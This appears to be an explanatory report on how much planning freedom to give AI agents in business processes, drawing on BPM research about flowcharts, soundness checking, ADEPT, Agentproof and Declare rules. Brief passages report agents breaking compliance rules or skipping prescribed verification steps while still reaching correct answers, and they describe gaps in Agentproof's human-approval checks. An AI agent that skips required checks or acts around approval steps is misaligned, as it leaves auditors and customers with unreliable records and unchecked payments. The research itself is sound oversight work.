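# Agent flexibility and predictability: what process modelling research shows about how much planning freedom to give AI agents

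## Planning freedom, predictability and three kinds of process model

Business process management (BPM) is the field that studies how organisations design, run and improve repeated work, such as paying refunds or admitting patients. Its researchers have argued for decades about whether an organisation should prescribe every step of a procedure in advance or leave part of the choice and order of steps to whoever carries out the work. Planning freedom is the share of those decisions that the organisation leaves open. Organisations that hand procedures to AI agents now face the same choice and can draw on what BPM has learned from human workers and conventional software.

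### Processes, traces and agents

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) begins with the textbook definition of a business process as a set of coordinated activities that together achieve a business goal. An activity is one unit of work, such as verifying an identity. A case is one run of the process, such as handling a mortgage request or an insurance claim (van der Aalst and Jablonski, *Dealing with workflow change*, 2000). Information systems usually record this work as entries, each with a case identifier, an activity name and a time (van der Aalst, *Process Mining*). Sorting one case's entries by time gives its trace, the ordered list of its activities.

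For example, a company might refund customers for faulty goods through a process with four activities: verify the customer's identity (V), collect evidence (E), pay (P) and notify the customer (N). One customer's claim is a case. If a clerk does the work in that order, the trace is V, E, P, N.

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) defines an agent as software that can sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) also counts people and robots as agents, and reserves "AI agent" for one that deliberates using AI methods such as large language models. It distinguishes automation, which runs a predefined workflow exactly as specified, from autonomy, where an agent chooses how to act within limits. In practice, an AI agent is often a language model in a loop that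 reads the case, calls a tool (such as a database lookup or a payment function), reads the result and picks the next call. The log of tool calls serves as the trace, so researchers can compare an agent's work with a process model much as they would a clerk's.

Adaptability matters because no designer foresees every case. Dumas and colleagues point out that a system with all its decisions fixed in advance may have to stop or wait for a human when it meets a situation for which it has no procedure. Events outside the normal course of the process are called exceptions. Van der Aalst describes a pattern found in most processes, in which about 20% of the distinct routes account for 80% of the cases. The remaining 20% of cases follow the other 80% of routes and often cause most of the performance and compliance problems. A flowchart of a company's ordinary refunds could therefore leave out most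 of the routes that refunds take.

Predictability matters because someone is accountable for the work. Schabert and Peters (2026) argue in *One Step at a Time* that, besides a correct outcome, organisations need to know beforehand how a process will run and afterwards how it did run, step by step. Calvanese and colleagues add that agents built on language models are difficult to test and debug, and may break compliance rules or disregard social norms in pursuit of a goal.

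The wording of a single instruction can shift the balance between planning freedom and predictability. Calvanese and colleagues imagine an agent that must reject student assignments handed in after the deadline. The university could instruct it to retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in the database, and then email the student. Alternatively, the university could just prohibit the agent from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. Under the prohibition, the agent may send the email before or after making the record, and the prohibition alone does not require a record at all.

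### What "predictable" can mean

A manager who asks for a predictable agent may want it to take the same path each time, break no rules, or reliably reach a correct result. An agent can do one of these without doing the others.

The most literal reading of predictability is that an agent takes the same path each time. Schabert and Peters measure this as path consistency, the share of runs that follow the most common sequence of steps, and count only runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools. A constant path is hard to guarantee with language models. A small difference in what a tool returns can make two runs take different paths even if the model always picks the most likely next word, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), and arithmetic rounding or hardware differences can do the same when the inputs are identical.

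Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' tool use varies between runs by giving six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The average similarity between runs was 0.87, where 1 means the same tools in the same order every time, and it fell to 0.79 on deliberately vague requests. Those models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures are dated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran each task five times. Their agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

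An agent can vary the order of its steps a good deal without breaking any rules. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks in which a language model judge finds no violation. They applied this measure to τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, with four constraints that included verifying identity and charging or refunding the right amount. The newest models broke the constraints much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models. When the rules are a written procedure, researchers use the term process adherence for the extent to which a run carries out the prescribed steps, whether or not its answer is right.

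A reliably correct result is a matter of repeated success, and one success is weak evidence for it. *GraphACM* (2026) makes the point that the final outcome reveals little about the actions in between or about whether the agent would succeed again. One stricter measure is pass^3, the share of cases that an agent completes correctly in all three of three repeated runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, would manage this in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Consistency of outcome is something else again. Rabanser and colleagues score it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1 and four in five score 0.36, but five failures in five also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. (Their own term "predictability" refers to whether an agent's stated confidence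 matches its success.)

Consistent paths and correct results go together to some extent. Yagubyan split combinations of model and task at the median similarity of their tool sequences, and found that 90% of runs were correct in the more similar half, against 61% in the less similar half. Part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since an awkward request can cause both more varied paths and more errors. Across models, the relation can even reverse. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have several ways of solving a task. A changing path is therefore a reason to examine an agent closely, but is weak grounds for rejecting it without other evidence.

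Agents can also reach the right answer without following the prescribed process. In the tests by Schabert and Peters, agents checking business customers sometimes answered correctly without running any of the prescribed verification tools. A benchmark that scores only answers would count such a run as a success, even though an auditor would find a check missing.

### Three ways of fixing the permitted traces

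A process model divides traces into those it permits and those it forbids. De Giacomo and colleagues define a specification as a subset of all possible traces. Two models can look quite different and still permit exactly the same traces, as an example in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) shows. The look of a diagram is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom the model gives.

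A flowchart model, which researchers also call imperative, defines the set of allowed routes by drawing them. Any route that isn't drawn is forbidden. The main standard is BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), in which boxes stand for activities, arrows for their order, and diamonds for the points where the flow splits or joins. One drawing can allow several routes. In van der Aalst's example, a cook may add three pizza toppings in any order, and one pair of diamonds covers all six sequences. Designers can test such a model before anyone uses it, for instance for soundness, which means roughly that every case can finish cleanly and every step can be reached.

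A declarative model permits every trace that breaks none of its rules. With no rules it permits everything, and each new rule can only narrow the set of permitted traces. *Process Flexibility*, a 2008 survey by Schonenberg, Mans and colleagues, explains that a designer who wants to give workers more freedom has to add paths to a flowchart, but removes or weakens a rule in a declarative model. Declare, a widely studied declarative language, expresses its rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what happens before, after or eventually.

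Case management lets the worker who handles a case choose among the activities that its state and data make available. These activities change as information comes in. If a customer attaches a receipt to the claim form, the evidence may already be complete, and the clerk can go straight to payment. A receipt that looks forged may allow an investigation that ordinary claims never include. FLOWer, a commercial system built on this idea, was widely used in industry, and Schonenberg and colleagues mention insurance claims as one of its successful applications.

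### Four kinds of flexibility

A process can also gain freedom after the designer has finished the model. Schonenberg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of flexibility by when and how an alternative route becomes possible, and they apply these categories to both flowchart and declarative models.

Flexibility by design means the model includes the alternatives from the start, as parallel branches, choices or loops. A refund flowchart that allows V and E in either order has a little of this flexibility. The method covers only the alternatives the designer foresees, and a diagram with every conceivable route may become too complex to use.

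Flexibility by deviation lets one case depart from the model without changing the model. The survey's examples come from hospitals, where staff may triage an emergency patient before registering them, or start surgery without the usual evaluation. Software can support this with operations such as skip, redo and undo. Undo moves the case back to the point before a step but does not reverse what the step did, such as issuing a refund or sending a letter. Declarative models allow deviation through optional rules, which a worker may break.

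With flexibility by underspecification, the designer knowingly leaves a gap in the process, and someone fills it during the case. The refund process might have a placeholder called "establish the facts" between verification and payment. Filling it from a stock of ready-made fragments is called late binding. Composing a new fragment is called late modelling, which Schonenberg and colleagues thought only highly skilled people could do. An AI agent that plans its own steps inside one stage of a fixed process is filling a gap in much the same way.

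Flexibility by change alters the model itself while cases are under way, either for selected cases or for all new ones. If the refund company drops the evidence step, it has to decide whether to abort the claims already in progress, restart them, finish them under the old model or move them to the matching point in the new one. A clerk may skip the evidence step under either change or deviation, but a deviation leaves the original model in place, so an auditor can see the departure from it. After a change, the auditor would judge the case against the new model.

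None of the four systems in the survey offered the full range. FLOWer supported nearly all the deviation operations but no changes to the model. ADEPT1, a system with applications in health care, allowed changes to the model of a running case but none of the deviation operations.

### Counting the routes of a refund claim

The refund process is small enough that we can count every trace. We first assume that each claim includes all four activities exactly once, and that "followed by" means at any later point.

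| What restricts the order | Permitted orders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence | VEPN | 1 |
| A flowchart with V and E in parallel | VEPN, EVPN | 2 |
| Two rules: "V before P" and "every P is followed by N" | EVPN, VEPN, VPEN, VPNE | 4 |
| Nothing | Every order | 24 |

The two rules force the order V, P, N and allow E in any of four positions. In two of the four orders, the company pays before collecting any evidence. That might suit a shop that trusts its regular customers but alarm an insurer. The rules allow these two orders only because nobody wrote a rule against them, and the flowchart excludes them only because nobody drew them. An oversight in a flowchart therefore tends to block a route that someone will need, while a missing rule tends to allow one that nobody wanted.

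Now suppose that the worker may skip activities but not repeat them. There are 65 possible traces: one with no activities, 4 with one, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. The two rules permit 21 of them. Only 5 of the 21 include a payment: the trace V, P, N and the four complete orders in the table. The other 16 include no payment, so they cannot break either rule, because both apply only to cases with a payment. One of the 16 is the empty trace, so an agent that closed every claim without doing anything would follow the same path each time and break no rule, but no customer would get a refund. If the worker may also repeat activities, the number of permitted traces is unlimited, and the rules allow a customer to be paid twice, as in V, P, P, N.

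Obeying the rules and getting the work done are thus separate requirements. De Giacomo and colleagues define them separately in their mathematics, with one set of traces for what the process permits and another for what each agent is trying to achieve. They observe that conventional process models build the goal into the designated end points. A claim that follows the fixed sequence cannot reach its end without a payment and a notification, but the two rules alone give nobody a reason to start.

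When the goal is separate, it also matters whose goal it is. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a traveller claiming expenses labels them as customer-facing or internal, and the label determines who reviews the claim. The process permits either label and has no way to check whether it is correct. A traveller with good paperwork does best to choose "customer-facing", whatever the money was spent on, because that reviewer aims to approve well-documented claims.

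The company could try to repair the refund rules by adding two more, "P must occur" and "E before P". If activities can still be skipped but not repeated, the four rules permit only the traces VEPN and EVPN, the same two as the flowchart with parallel branches. But some claims should be refused. The right trace for an unfounded claim is VEN, which the two original rules permit and the four rules forbid. For a valid claim, the same trace leaves the customer without money that the company owes. Rules about the order of activities can't distinguish these two claims, so the company needs either rules that refer to the evidence or a worker who can judge it.

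## BPMN flowcharts: what can be checked before a process runs

The refund company could draw its two permitted orders, VEPN and EVPN, as a BPMN flowchart. Software can then check every route through it before the first customer files a claim, so the designer can correct some mistakes that would otherwise appear during a case.

### Tasks, gateways and tokens

In BPMN, boxes are tasks, diamonds are gateways, and circles are events, such as the arrival of a claim. At an exclusive gateway, which is blank or marked with an X, a case follows exactly one outgoing arrow. For example, claims under €100 might follow one arrow and larger claims another. At a parallel gateway, marked with a plus sign, a case follows every outgoing arrow.

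Designers explain how a diagram behaves by imagining tokens that move along the arrows. The start event creates one token. A task consumes the token on its incoming arrow and puts a new one on its outgoing arrow when the work is finished. A parallel split turns one token into several, one for each branch, and a parallel join waits for a token from every branch before it releases a single token. An exclusive split sends the token down one branch, and an exclusive merge passes on every token as it arrives, without waiting for others.

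The refund flowchart starts with a parallel split that leads to V (verify identity) and E (collect evidence). A parallel join follows, then P (pay), N (notify) and the end event.

A checker needs more exact rules than this, and Petri nets, a mathematical notation older than BPMN, provide them. A Petri net has transitions and places, and the places hold tokens. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The number of tokens in each place gives the state of the case.

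The translation is largely mechanical. Each arrow becomes a place, and each task or parallel gateway becomes a transition. An exclusive gateway becomes several transitions, one for each outgoing arrow if it is a split or each incoming arrow if it is a merge. The refund flowchart becomes a net with eight places and six transitions. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, translates a complaints process in the same way. It notes that BPMN had no formal semantics, a mathematical definition of how a diagram behaves. Version 2.0 of the standard, from 2011, added rules for execution.

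### Soundness and how a checker tests it

A net with one start place and one end place is sound if it meets three conditions, which van der Aalst and colleagues define as follows:

1. Option to complete: from every state that a case can reach, it can still reach the state with one token in the end place and none anywhere else.
2. Proper completion: once a token is in the end place, all other places are empty.
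3. No dead transitions: every transition can fire in at least one run.

The most direct way to test these conditions is to list all the reachable states. The checker puts one token in the start place, tries every transition that can fire, and records each new state. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The refund net has eight reachable states: one at the start, four in the middle (neither check done, only V done, only E done, both done), one before payment, one before notification and one at the end. The checker then works backwards from the end state and marks every state that can lead to it. Any state left unmarked violates the first condition.

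The Model Checking Contest's *IBMB2S565S3960 form*, which describes a test problem for verification software, states the soundness check as the formula AGEF sink. The formula means that at every point on every path (AG), some continuation eventually reaches (EF) the end place (the sink).

The formula requires only that the case can finish, so a sound process may still run forever. In the complaints process of van der Aalst and colleagues, an employee may check how a complaint was handled and send it back for another round. The process is sound because the checker could always approve the work next time. But the model doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a strict checker, or an AI agent in that role, could send the same complaint back indefinitely.

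Listing states can take a lot of computation. Ten parallel branches with one task each have 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, and a faulty loop that keeps creating tokens has infinitely many states. For ordinary workflow nets, it is still always possible to get a correct answer. One method adds a transition from the end place back to the start and checks that the enlarged net is live (every transition can always fire again later) and bounded (no place can collect tokens without limit). In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the net.

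Real diagrams usually take far less time to check than the worst case. Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis on demand*, checked industrial models in a few milliseconds each, which is fast enough to test a diagram while the designer is drawing it. A newer tool, described by Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues (2024) in *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models*, also explains the errors it finds and suggests corrections.

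### Two faults in the refund flowchart

Suppose the company decides that one check per claim is enough. Regular customers need only supply evidence, and new customers with small claims need only prove their identity. The designer changes the parallel split to an exclusive one but forgets to change the join. Each claim now goes through either V or E, and the process deadlocks because the parallel join waits for a second token that never arrives. The checker finds five reachable states, two of them deadlocks, and reports that the join, P and N can never fire, so no customer gets a refund.

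Suppose the designer keeps the parallel split but closes it with an exclusive merge. The split creates two tokens, and the merge passes each one on to P. In one run, the clerk verifies the identity, pays and notifies the customer before anyone has collected evidence. Then someone collects the evidence, and the second token triggers another payment and notice. The trace is V, P, N, E, P, N. Researchers call this fault a lack of synchronisation.

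| Refund flowchart | Reachable states | Conditions violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel split, parallel join | 8 | None | One payment per claim |
| Exclusive split, parallel join | 5 | Option to complete; no dead transitions | Every claim stops after one check |
| Parallel split, exclusive merge | 23 | Option to complete; proper completion | Two payments for every claim that runs to the end |

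The second fault is more dangerous in use because a double payment can go unnoticed. Under BPMN's rules, a case ends when no tokens remain, so the software would record a claim paid twice as a normal completion. The first fault is easier to catch because a clerk will soon notice that claims have stopped moving.

A designer can cause the same double payment without drawing a wrong gateway. BPMN allows several arrows to run into a task, and the task then runs once for each token that arrives. If arrows ran from V and E directly to P, the customer would be paid twice. *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* found that the two main kinds of syntactic error in the BPMN diagrams it examined were multiple arrows into or out of tasks and elements left unconnected.

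### How often real models fail

The best-documented errors are in the SAP reference model, a set of diagrams SAP supplied as a blueprint for companies installing its business software. The version researchers studied dates from 2000 and contains 604 process models. They use event-driven process chains, an older notation whose splits and joins work much like BPMN's.

In *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) tested these diagrams for relaxed soundness, a lenient standard under which each element must take part in at least one run that finishes properly, even if other runs get stuck. At least 34 of the 604 models (5.6%) failed. One failing model, for creating quality certificates, had a parallel split closed by an exclusive merge, the same mistake as in the double refund.

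The stricter test of full soundness gave a much higher figure. In *On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors*, Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst (2007) applied it to the SAP models and three other collections made by practitioners. They first simplified each diagram with rules that expose common errors, then explored the states of any diagrams they could not fully simplify.

| Collection | Models | With errors | Share |
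|---|---|---|---|
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
| Service-sector project, Germany | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Financial industry project, Austria | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| All | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

Faulty models had 43 elements on average, compared with 18 for correct ones. More than half of the models with at least 48 elements contained an error. Models built from neatly nested blocks, where each split has a matching join, also had fewer errors, and the Austrian collection was the most neatly structured and the least faulty. These are correlations, and large models probably also describe more difficult processes.

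Fahland and colleagues checked 735 models from an IBM collection for deadlocks and lack of synchronisation, and found an even higher failure rate, with about half of the models unsound. The models came from financial services, telecommunications and other industries. The researchers compared Woflan, a tool made for workflow nets; LoLA, a general Petri net checker; and a technique that cuts a diagram into fragments with one entry and one exit and checks each fragment separately.

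The failure rates range from 3% to 50%, so they do not help a manager much in predicting whether a new diagram will fail. Companies also drew many of these models as documentation. A person who sees the wrong symbol in a diamond will usually guess what the designer meant, but software that executes the diagram will not. The figures are better evidence of how often experienced modellers make such mistakes when no tool checks their work.

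### What a sound model can still get wrong

Van der Aalst and colleagues describe soundness as a test for anomalies that a checker can detect without domain knowledge. This makes the test easy to apply, but it can't show whether a process handles refunds correctly. A flowchart with the fixed order P, V, E, N is sound even though it pays every claimant before checking who they are, and so is a flowchart with no payment step.

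Basic soundness checks also ignore data. They treat every exclusive split as a free choice, without examining the conditions on the arrows. If one arrow is for claims below €100 and the other for claims above €100, the model passes even though a claim for exactly €100 would get stuck at the split. The net also omits the staff and equipment that tasks need.

When the checker finds a real error, someone still has to decide what the process should be. Mendling and colleagues explain that the process owner could fix the faulty certificate diagram by changing either the split or the merge, and that choosing between them requires knowledge of the process. Other errors can't be fixed by changing a gateway. Van der Aalst and colleagues report that one part of an SAP recruitment model followed a vacant position while another followed a job application. The designer had mixed up two kinds of case and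 assumed one application per position, so the model deadlocked when several people applied.

Besides soundness, a company can check its own requirements, for example that P never comes before V, against the same reachable states. The answers are reliable, but they cover only the requirements the company wrote down.

### Exceptions the designer foresees

A soundness check reveals little about exceptions if the diagram omits them, as many do. Mendling and colleagues chose their lenient test partly because modellers often draw the expected course of a process without dealing explicitly with exceptions.

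BPMN has symbols for such situations. A designer can attach an error event to the edge of a task and draw an arrow from it to an alternative route. If the refund company's bank rejects a payment because the customer's account has closed, the error event interrupts P, and the token moves to a new task, "ask for new bank details", before returning to P. A timer event can similarly redirect the token if a customer does not send evidence within, say, 30 days.

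BPMN offers compensation for tasks that have already finished, which an error event cannot help with. The designer pairs a task with another that counteracts its effects, such as "recover the money" for P. If the company discovers after paying that a receipt was forged, the process can trigger this second task. Compensation is new work that can itself fail, since the customer may already have spent the money.

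In *Workflow Exception Patterns*, Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede (2006) distinguish five kinds of exception: a task fails, a deadline passes, a person or other resource is unavailable, an outside event interferes, or the case breaks a constraint. For each one, the designer has to make three choices. The first is how to treat the task, for which they list 15 options, such as restarting it or giving it to someone else. The second is whether to continue the case, cancel it, or cancel all cases of the process. The third is whether to roll back earlier work, compensate for it, or do nothing. These choices make 135 combinations (15 × 3 × 3), though many do not suit a given exception.

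Even the small refund process has 20 pairs of activity and exception type to consider. Drawing a route for each makes the diagram several times its original size, and errors are more common in large diagrams. Cancellation also makes checking harder in principle. An error event that interrupts a group of tasks has to remove tokens wherever they are. Van der Aalst and colleagues prove that soundness is undecidable for nets with this ability, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such model. Checkers can still handle the many models that have a finite number of states.

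Even with all these symbols, an ordinary flowchart has no arrow for an event nobody foresaw. BPMN includes the ad-hoc sub-process, which lets the worker choose the order of the tasks inside it, but that is closer to case management than to an ordinary flowchart.

### A workflow system on the print-shop floor

Workers may go around the system when something happens that the flowchart leaves out. *Workflow from Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes this from fieldwork at a printing company that had introduced a workflow system on its shop floor. The printers already kept work moving by juggling several jobs across the machines, starting urgent work before its paperwork was ready, and helping one another when jobs piled up. The system required them to record each step of each job in order as they carried it out.

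The system disrupted the work, and the staff looked for ways to accommodate it. One was to print in their usual way and enter the records afterwards. The company could not switch the system off, because its contract required it to use the software to account for its services.

This is a detailed observation of one company using early-1990s software, and it does not measure how much time or money the system took. It does show that a rigid model can fail in ordinary work as well as in emergencies, because the printers routinely juggled jobs. It also suggests that a fixed process does not guarantee managers a reliable record of what happened. When staff fill in the steps afterwards, the log shows a tidy sequence that may have little to do with the order in which they did the work.

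### ADEPT: changing a case while it runs

Researchers in adaptive workflow replied that software can enforce a model and still let people change it when a case needs something different. The best-known such system is ADEPT, which Reichert and Dadam presented in *ADEPTflex* (1998). It lets a user insert, delete or move a task in a single running case, but blocks any change that would make the process incorrect.

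ADEPT can do this because it restricts how people draw processes. Every split must have a matching join, and blocks can sit inside one another but not overlap, which rules out both refund faults. Each type of change has conditions that the system tests before applying it. If the change meets them, a correct model stays correct, and the system doesn't have to list all the states again.

Suppose a clerk has verified a customer's identity and is collecting evidence when the receipt starts to look suspicious. The clerk asks to insert a fraud investigation before payment. ADEPT first checks how far the case has progressed. The insertion is possible only because the payment has not started. ADEPT also checks the data. If the investigation needs the receipt, an earlier task must supply it. For the same reason, the clerk could not delete the verification task (V) if the payment task (P) takes the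 customer's account number from it, unless the number also came from somewhere else.

Changes to the order of parallel tasks need a further check. The clerk could make E wait for V, or V wait for E. If the clerk tried to do both, the system would reject the second change because each task would be waiting for the other.

When the company revises the process for everyone, it must decide how to handle claims already under way. In later work on ADEPT, Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2004) developed a criterion that lets a case move to the new model if the steps it has already taken would also have been possible there. If the company replaces the parallel checks with the fixed sequence V, E, P, N, a claim with only V completed can move to the new version, but one with only E completed has to finish under the old version because the new one requires V first.

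ADEPT therefore removes much of the need to foresee every exception, but someone still has to notice the problem and work out a suitable change. It also preserves only formal correctness. A clerk could insert a second payment task in the right place with all its data available, and the structure would remain sound, so the company still needs rules about who may change what. ADEPT probably would not have satisfied the printers, because they rearranged their work continually and a formal change request for each rearrangement would have added to the records they had to keep.

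### Agentproof: the same kind of check for AI agents

Developers of AI agents often write flowcharts too, in code. In frameworks such as LangGraph, they define a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls, routing decisions or human approvals, and whose arrows show what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that extracts this graph from four such frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

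Agentproof applies six structural checks. It checks that the start leads to every exit, that every node reachable from the start can lead to an exit, and that every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow. It also checks that every arrow from a routing node carries a condition, that every tool node declares its tools, and that the graph includes a human step. An optional version of the last check temporarily removes all human steps and looks for a path from the start to a sensitive tool, such as a payment. If there is one, the agent could use that tool without approval.

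One of the test workflows sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal ones, drafts replies and sends them. The developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step, so those replies are never sent. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. A test run would reveal it only if it included a normal email.

Developers can also write rules about order, such as requiring a human review after each drafted email. The software turns each rule into a small automaton, which changes state as relevant events occur, and runs it along every path in the graph. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 such rules and compared this method with ten random simulated runs of each workflow. Checking every path found one violation that the random runs missed.

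The benchmark had 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these counts do not show how common such defects are in practice. They also acknowledge that some of the ten workflows without a human step may not need human approval. The structural checks are unlikely to be too slow, since they took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

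Agentproof's checks are weaker than a soundness check because they follow only one path through the graph at a time and have no rule for when a join must wait. Both faulty refund flowcharts would therefore pass. In the first, the path through V appears to continue to P and the end, although the real process would deadlock at the join. The second pays twice only when both branches run in the same case, and each path checked on its own contains one payment.

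The rules about order also have gaps. As the paper defines it, the automaton for "P is followed by N" registers a violation only if a second payment occurs before the notice. If a claim is paid once and the process ends without notifying the customer, the automaton stays in its waiting state and registers no violation. The rule language also cannot refer to earlier steps, so it cannot directly express "V before P". One of the paper's examples is labelled as approval for deploying software, but the rule requires the approval to come after the deployment.

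Other limits come from how Agentproof reads the code. In LangGraph, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it classifies a human review step without that word as a model call. Some frameworks let an agent add nodes while it is running, and someone must then check the new graph because the earlier results no longer apply.

Agentproof cannot check what will happen inside a node before the process runs. It can establish that a step called "assess evidence" has a route to an exit, but not whether the language model in that step will recognise a forged receipt. If the company gives a single node to an agent that can verify, collect evidence and pay in any order, the graph has only one box between start and end, and the order of the tool calls cannot be determined from it. Agentproof can apply the same rules as a monitor while the agent works, and block a call or alert a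 person, but the company then learns of a violation only when it occurs in a customer's case.

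## Declare: rules in place of a fixed order, and how people coped with them

If an agent handles a whole claim inside one box of the flowchart, the refund company needs another way to prevent a payment before the identity check. Declare does this with rules about which activities may, must or must not occur. *Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) aimed to ease a trade-off in existing systems, which tended either to support the process well or to leave workers free, but not both. *DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst) presented a prototype for loosely structured work.

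### Rules from templates

A designer writes a Declare model by choosing rule templates and filling in activity names. *Understanding Declare models* (Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues, 2014) sorts the templates into three groups. Existence rules set how often an activity occurs, or require it to come first or last. Relation rules make one activity depend on another, and negation rules exclude combinations.

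The table applies five templates to the activities verify (V), pay (P) and notify (N), and to a new activity, refer to the fraud team (F).

| Template | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(V, P) | P may occur only if V has occurred earlier | ¬P W V |
| Response(P, N) | After every P, N occurs at some later point | □(P → ◇N) |
| Chain response(P, N) | N occurs directly after every P | □(P → ○N) |
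| At most once(P) | P does not occur a second time | ¬◇(P ∧ ○◇P) |
| Not-coexistence(F, N) | F and N do not both occur in one case | ¬(◇F ∧ ◇N) |

In the formulas, □ means "at every point from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later point", and ○ means "at the next step". The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if ... then". W is a weak form of "until". Here it means that P does not occur until V occurs, and if V never occurs, neither does P.

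The notation is linear temporal logic over finite traces. Computer scientists first used temporal logic to describe programs that run indefinitely, where "eventually" sets no deadline. A refund claim ends, so "eventually" means before the case closes, and failing to send a required notice by then breaks the response rule. Moving to finite traces can completely change a formula's meaning. For example, □◇N requires infinitely many notices in an endless trace, but only that the last activity is N in a finite one.

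Rules can accommodate some exceptions without extra drawing. If the bank rejects a payment, the clerk can ask for new account details and pay again, because "V before P" and "every P is followed by N" allow any number of payments. The flowchart needed an error event and another arrow for this. But paying twice by mistake produces the same trace, V, P, P, N, so the at-most-once rule would block the legitimate retry as well as the mistake. To distinguish them, the designer has to model rejected and successful payments as different activities.

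### From rules to a list of possible next steps

Software compiles each formula into a finite automaton, as Agentproof does with its rules. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, meaning the case may end there.

The automaton for response(P, N) has two states. It starts in "nothing owed", an accepting state. A payment moves it to "notice owed", a non-accepting state, and a notice moves it back. If the case closes while a notice is owed, the software records a violation, which Agentproof's version of the same rule would miss.

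The automaton for Precedence(V, P) needs three states. It starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" when V occurs. If P occurs first, it moves to "broken" and stays there whatever activities follow.

At any moment, a rule has one of four statuses:

- Permanently satisfied: nothing that happens later can break it.
- Temporarily satisfied: the case could close now, but a later activity could break the rule.
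- Temporarily violated: the case cannot close yet, but a later activity could put this right.
- Permanently violated: nothing can put it right.

To work out what may happen next, the software combines the rules' automata into one. Each state of the combined automaton records the current state of every rule. The software marks the states from which the case can still reach an accepting state, and an activity remains possible if it leads to a marked state. With the two original refund rules, a worker would see the following.

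| Trace so far | V before P | Every P is followed by N | Possible next activities | Can the case close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied | V, E, N | Yes |
| V | Permanently satisfied | Temporarily satisfied | V, E, P, N | Yes |
| V, P | Permanently satisfied | Temporarily violated | V, E, P, N | No |
| V, P, N | Permanently satisfied | Temporarily satisfied | V, E, P, N | Yes |

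P is missing from the first row because it would permanently break the precedence rule. After V, the worker may verify the customer again, collect evidence (E), pay, or close the case without doing anything more. The list shows that these options are allowed, but the software doesn't recommend one over another.

### A hidden dependency in the refund rules

Suppose the company does not want to alert people it suspects of fraud. It adds the rule not-coexistence(F, N), so a claim referred to the fraud team never leads to a notice. A clerk verifies a customer, feels uneasy about the receipt and refers the claim, which makes the trace V, F. The fraud team finds nothing wrong, and the clerk wants to pay.

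No rule mentions both F and P, and each rule on its own would allow the payment. The customer's identity is verified, so "V before P" holds. The payment would leave a notice owed, but that is only a temporary violation. The fraud rule holds as long as no notice goes out. After V, F, P, however, one rule would require the company to send a notice and the fraud rule would forbid it, so the case could never close correctly. The combined automaton cannot reach an accepting state from there, so the software removes P from the list as soon as the clerk refers the claim.

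Researchers call such a restriction a hidden dependency because it follows from several rules together and no single rule states it. This one also works in reverse. Once the company has paid, a notice is required, which makes F impossible. If a clerk discovers after the payment that the receipt was forged, the rules forbid a referral to the fraud team.

Counting the traces gives the same result. If the worker may skip activities but not repeat them, the three rules permit 32 traces. Eleven of them include a referral, and none of those includes a payment.

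Ordinary rules can create hidden dependencies. In an example from Haisjackl and colleagues, one activity must be followed by another that must occur exactly once. In the refund process, this would mean every payment needs a later notice and each case has exactly one notice. No payment can then take place after the notice, because that payment would need a second notice.

Removing a hidden dependency can cause trouble too. The company might introduce an activity C, "fraud team clears the claim", and replace the fraud rule with "after F, no N until C", written in the logic as □(F → (¬N W C)). An honest customer can now receive a refund through V, F, C, P, N. But the new rules also permit V, F, P, C, N, in which the company pays a suspect before the fraud team has finished. The old rules prevented this by accident, so the company has to add "after F, no P until C" as well.

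### What software can check, and what it costs

Before the first case starts, the combined automaton can show whether the rules conflict. If no trace satisfies all of them, the automaton has no accepting state that a case can reach. It can also reveal dead activities, which occur in no permitted trace.

For example, a manager who wants every customer to hear from the company might add the rule "N must occur" to the original fraud rule. F is then a dead activity, because every claim needs a notice and a notice excludes a referral. If another manager wants the fraud team to see every claim and adds "F must occur", the rules conflict and no claim can close without breaking a rule.

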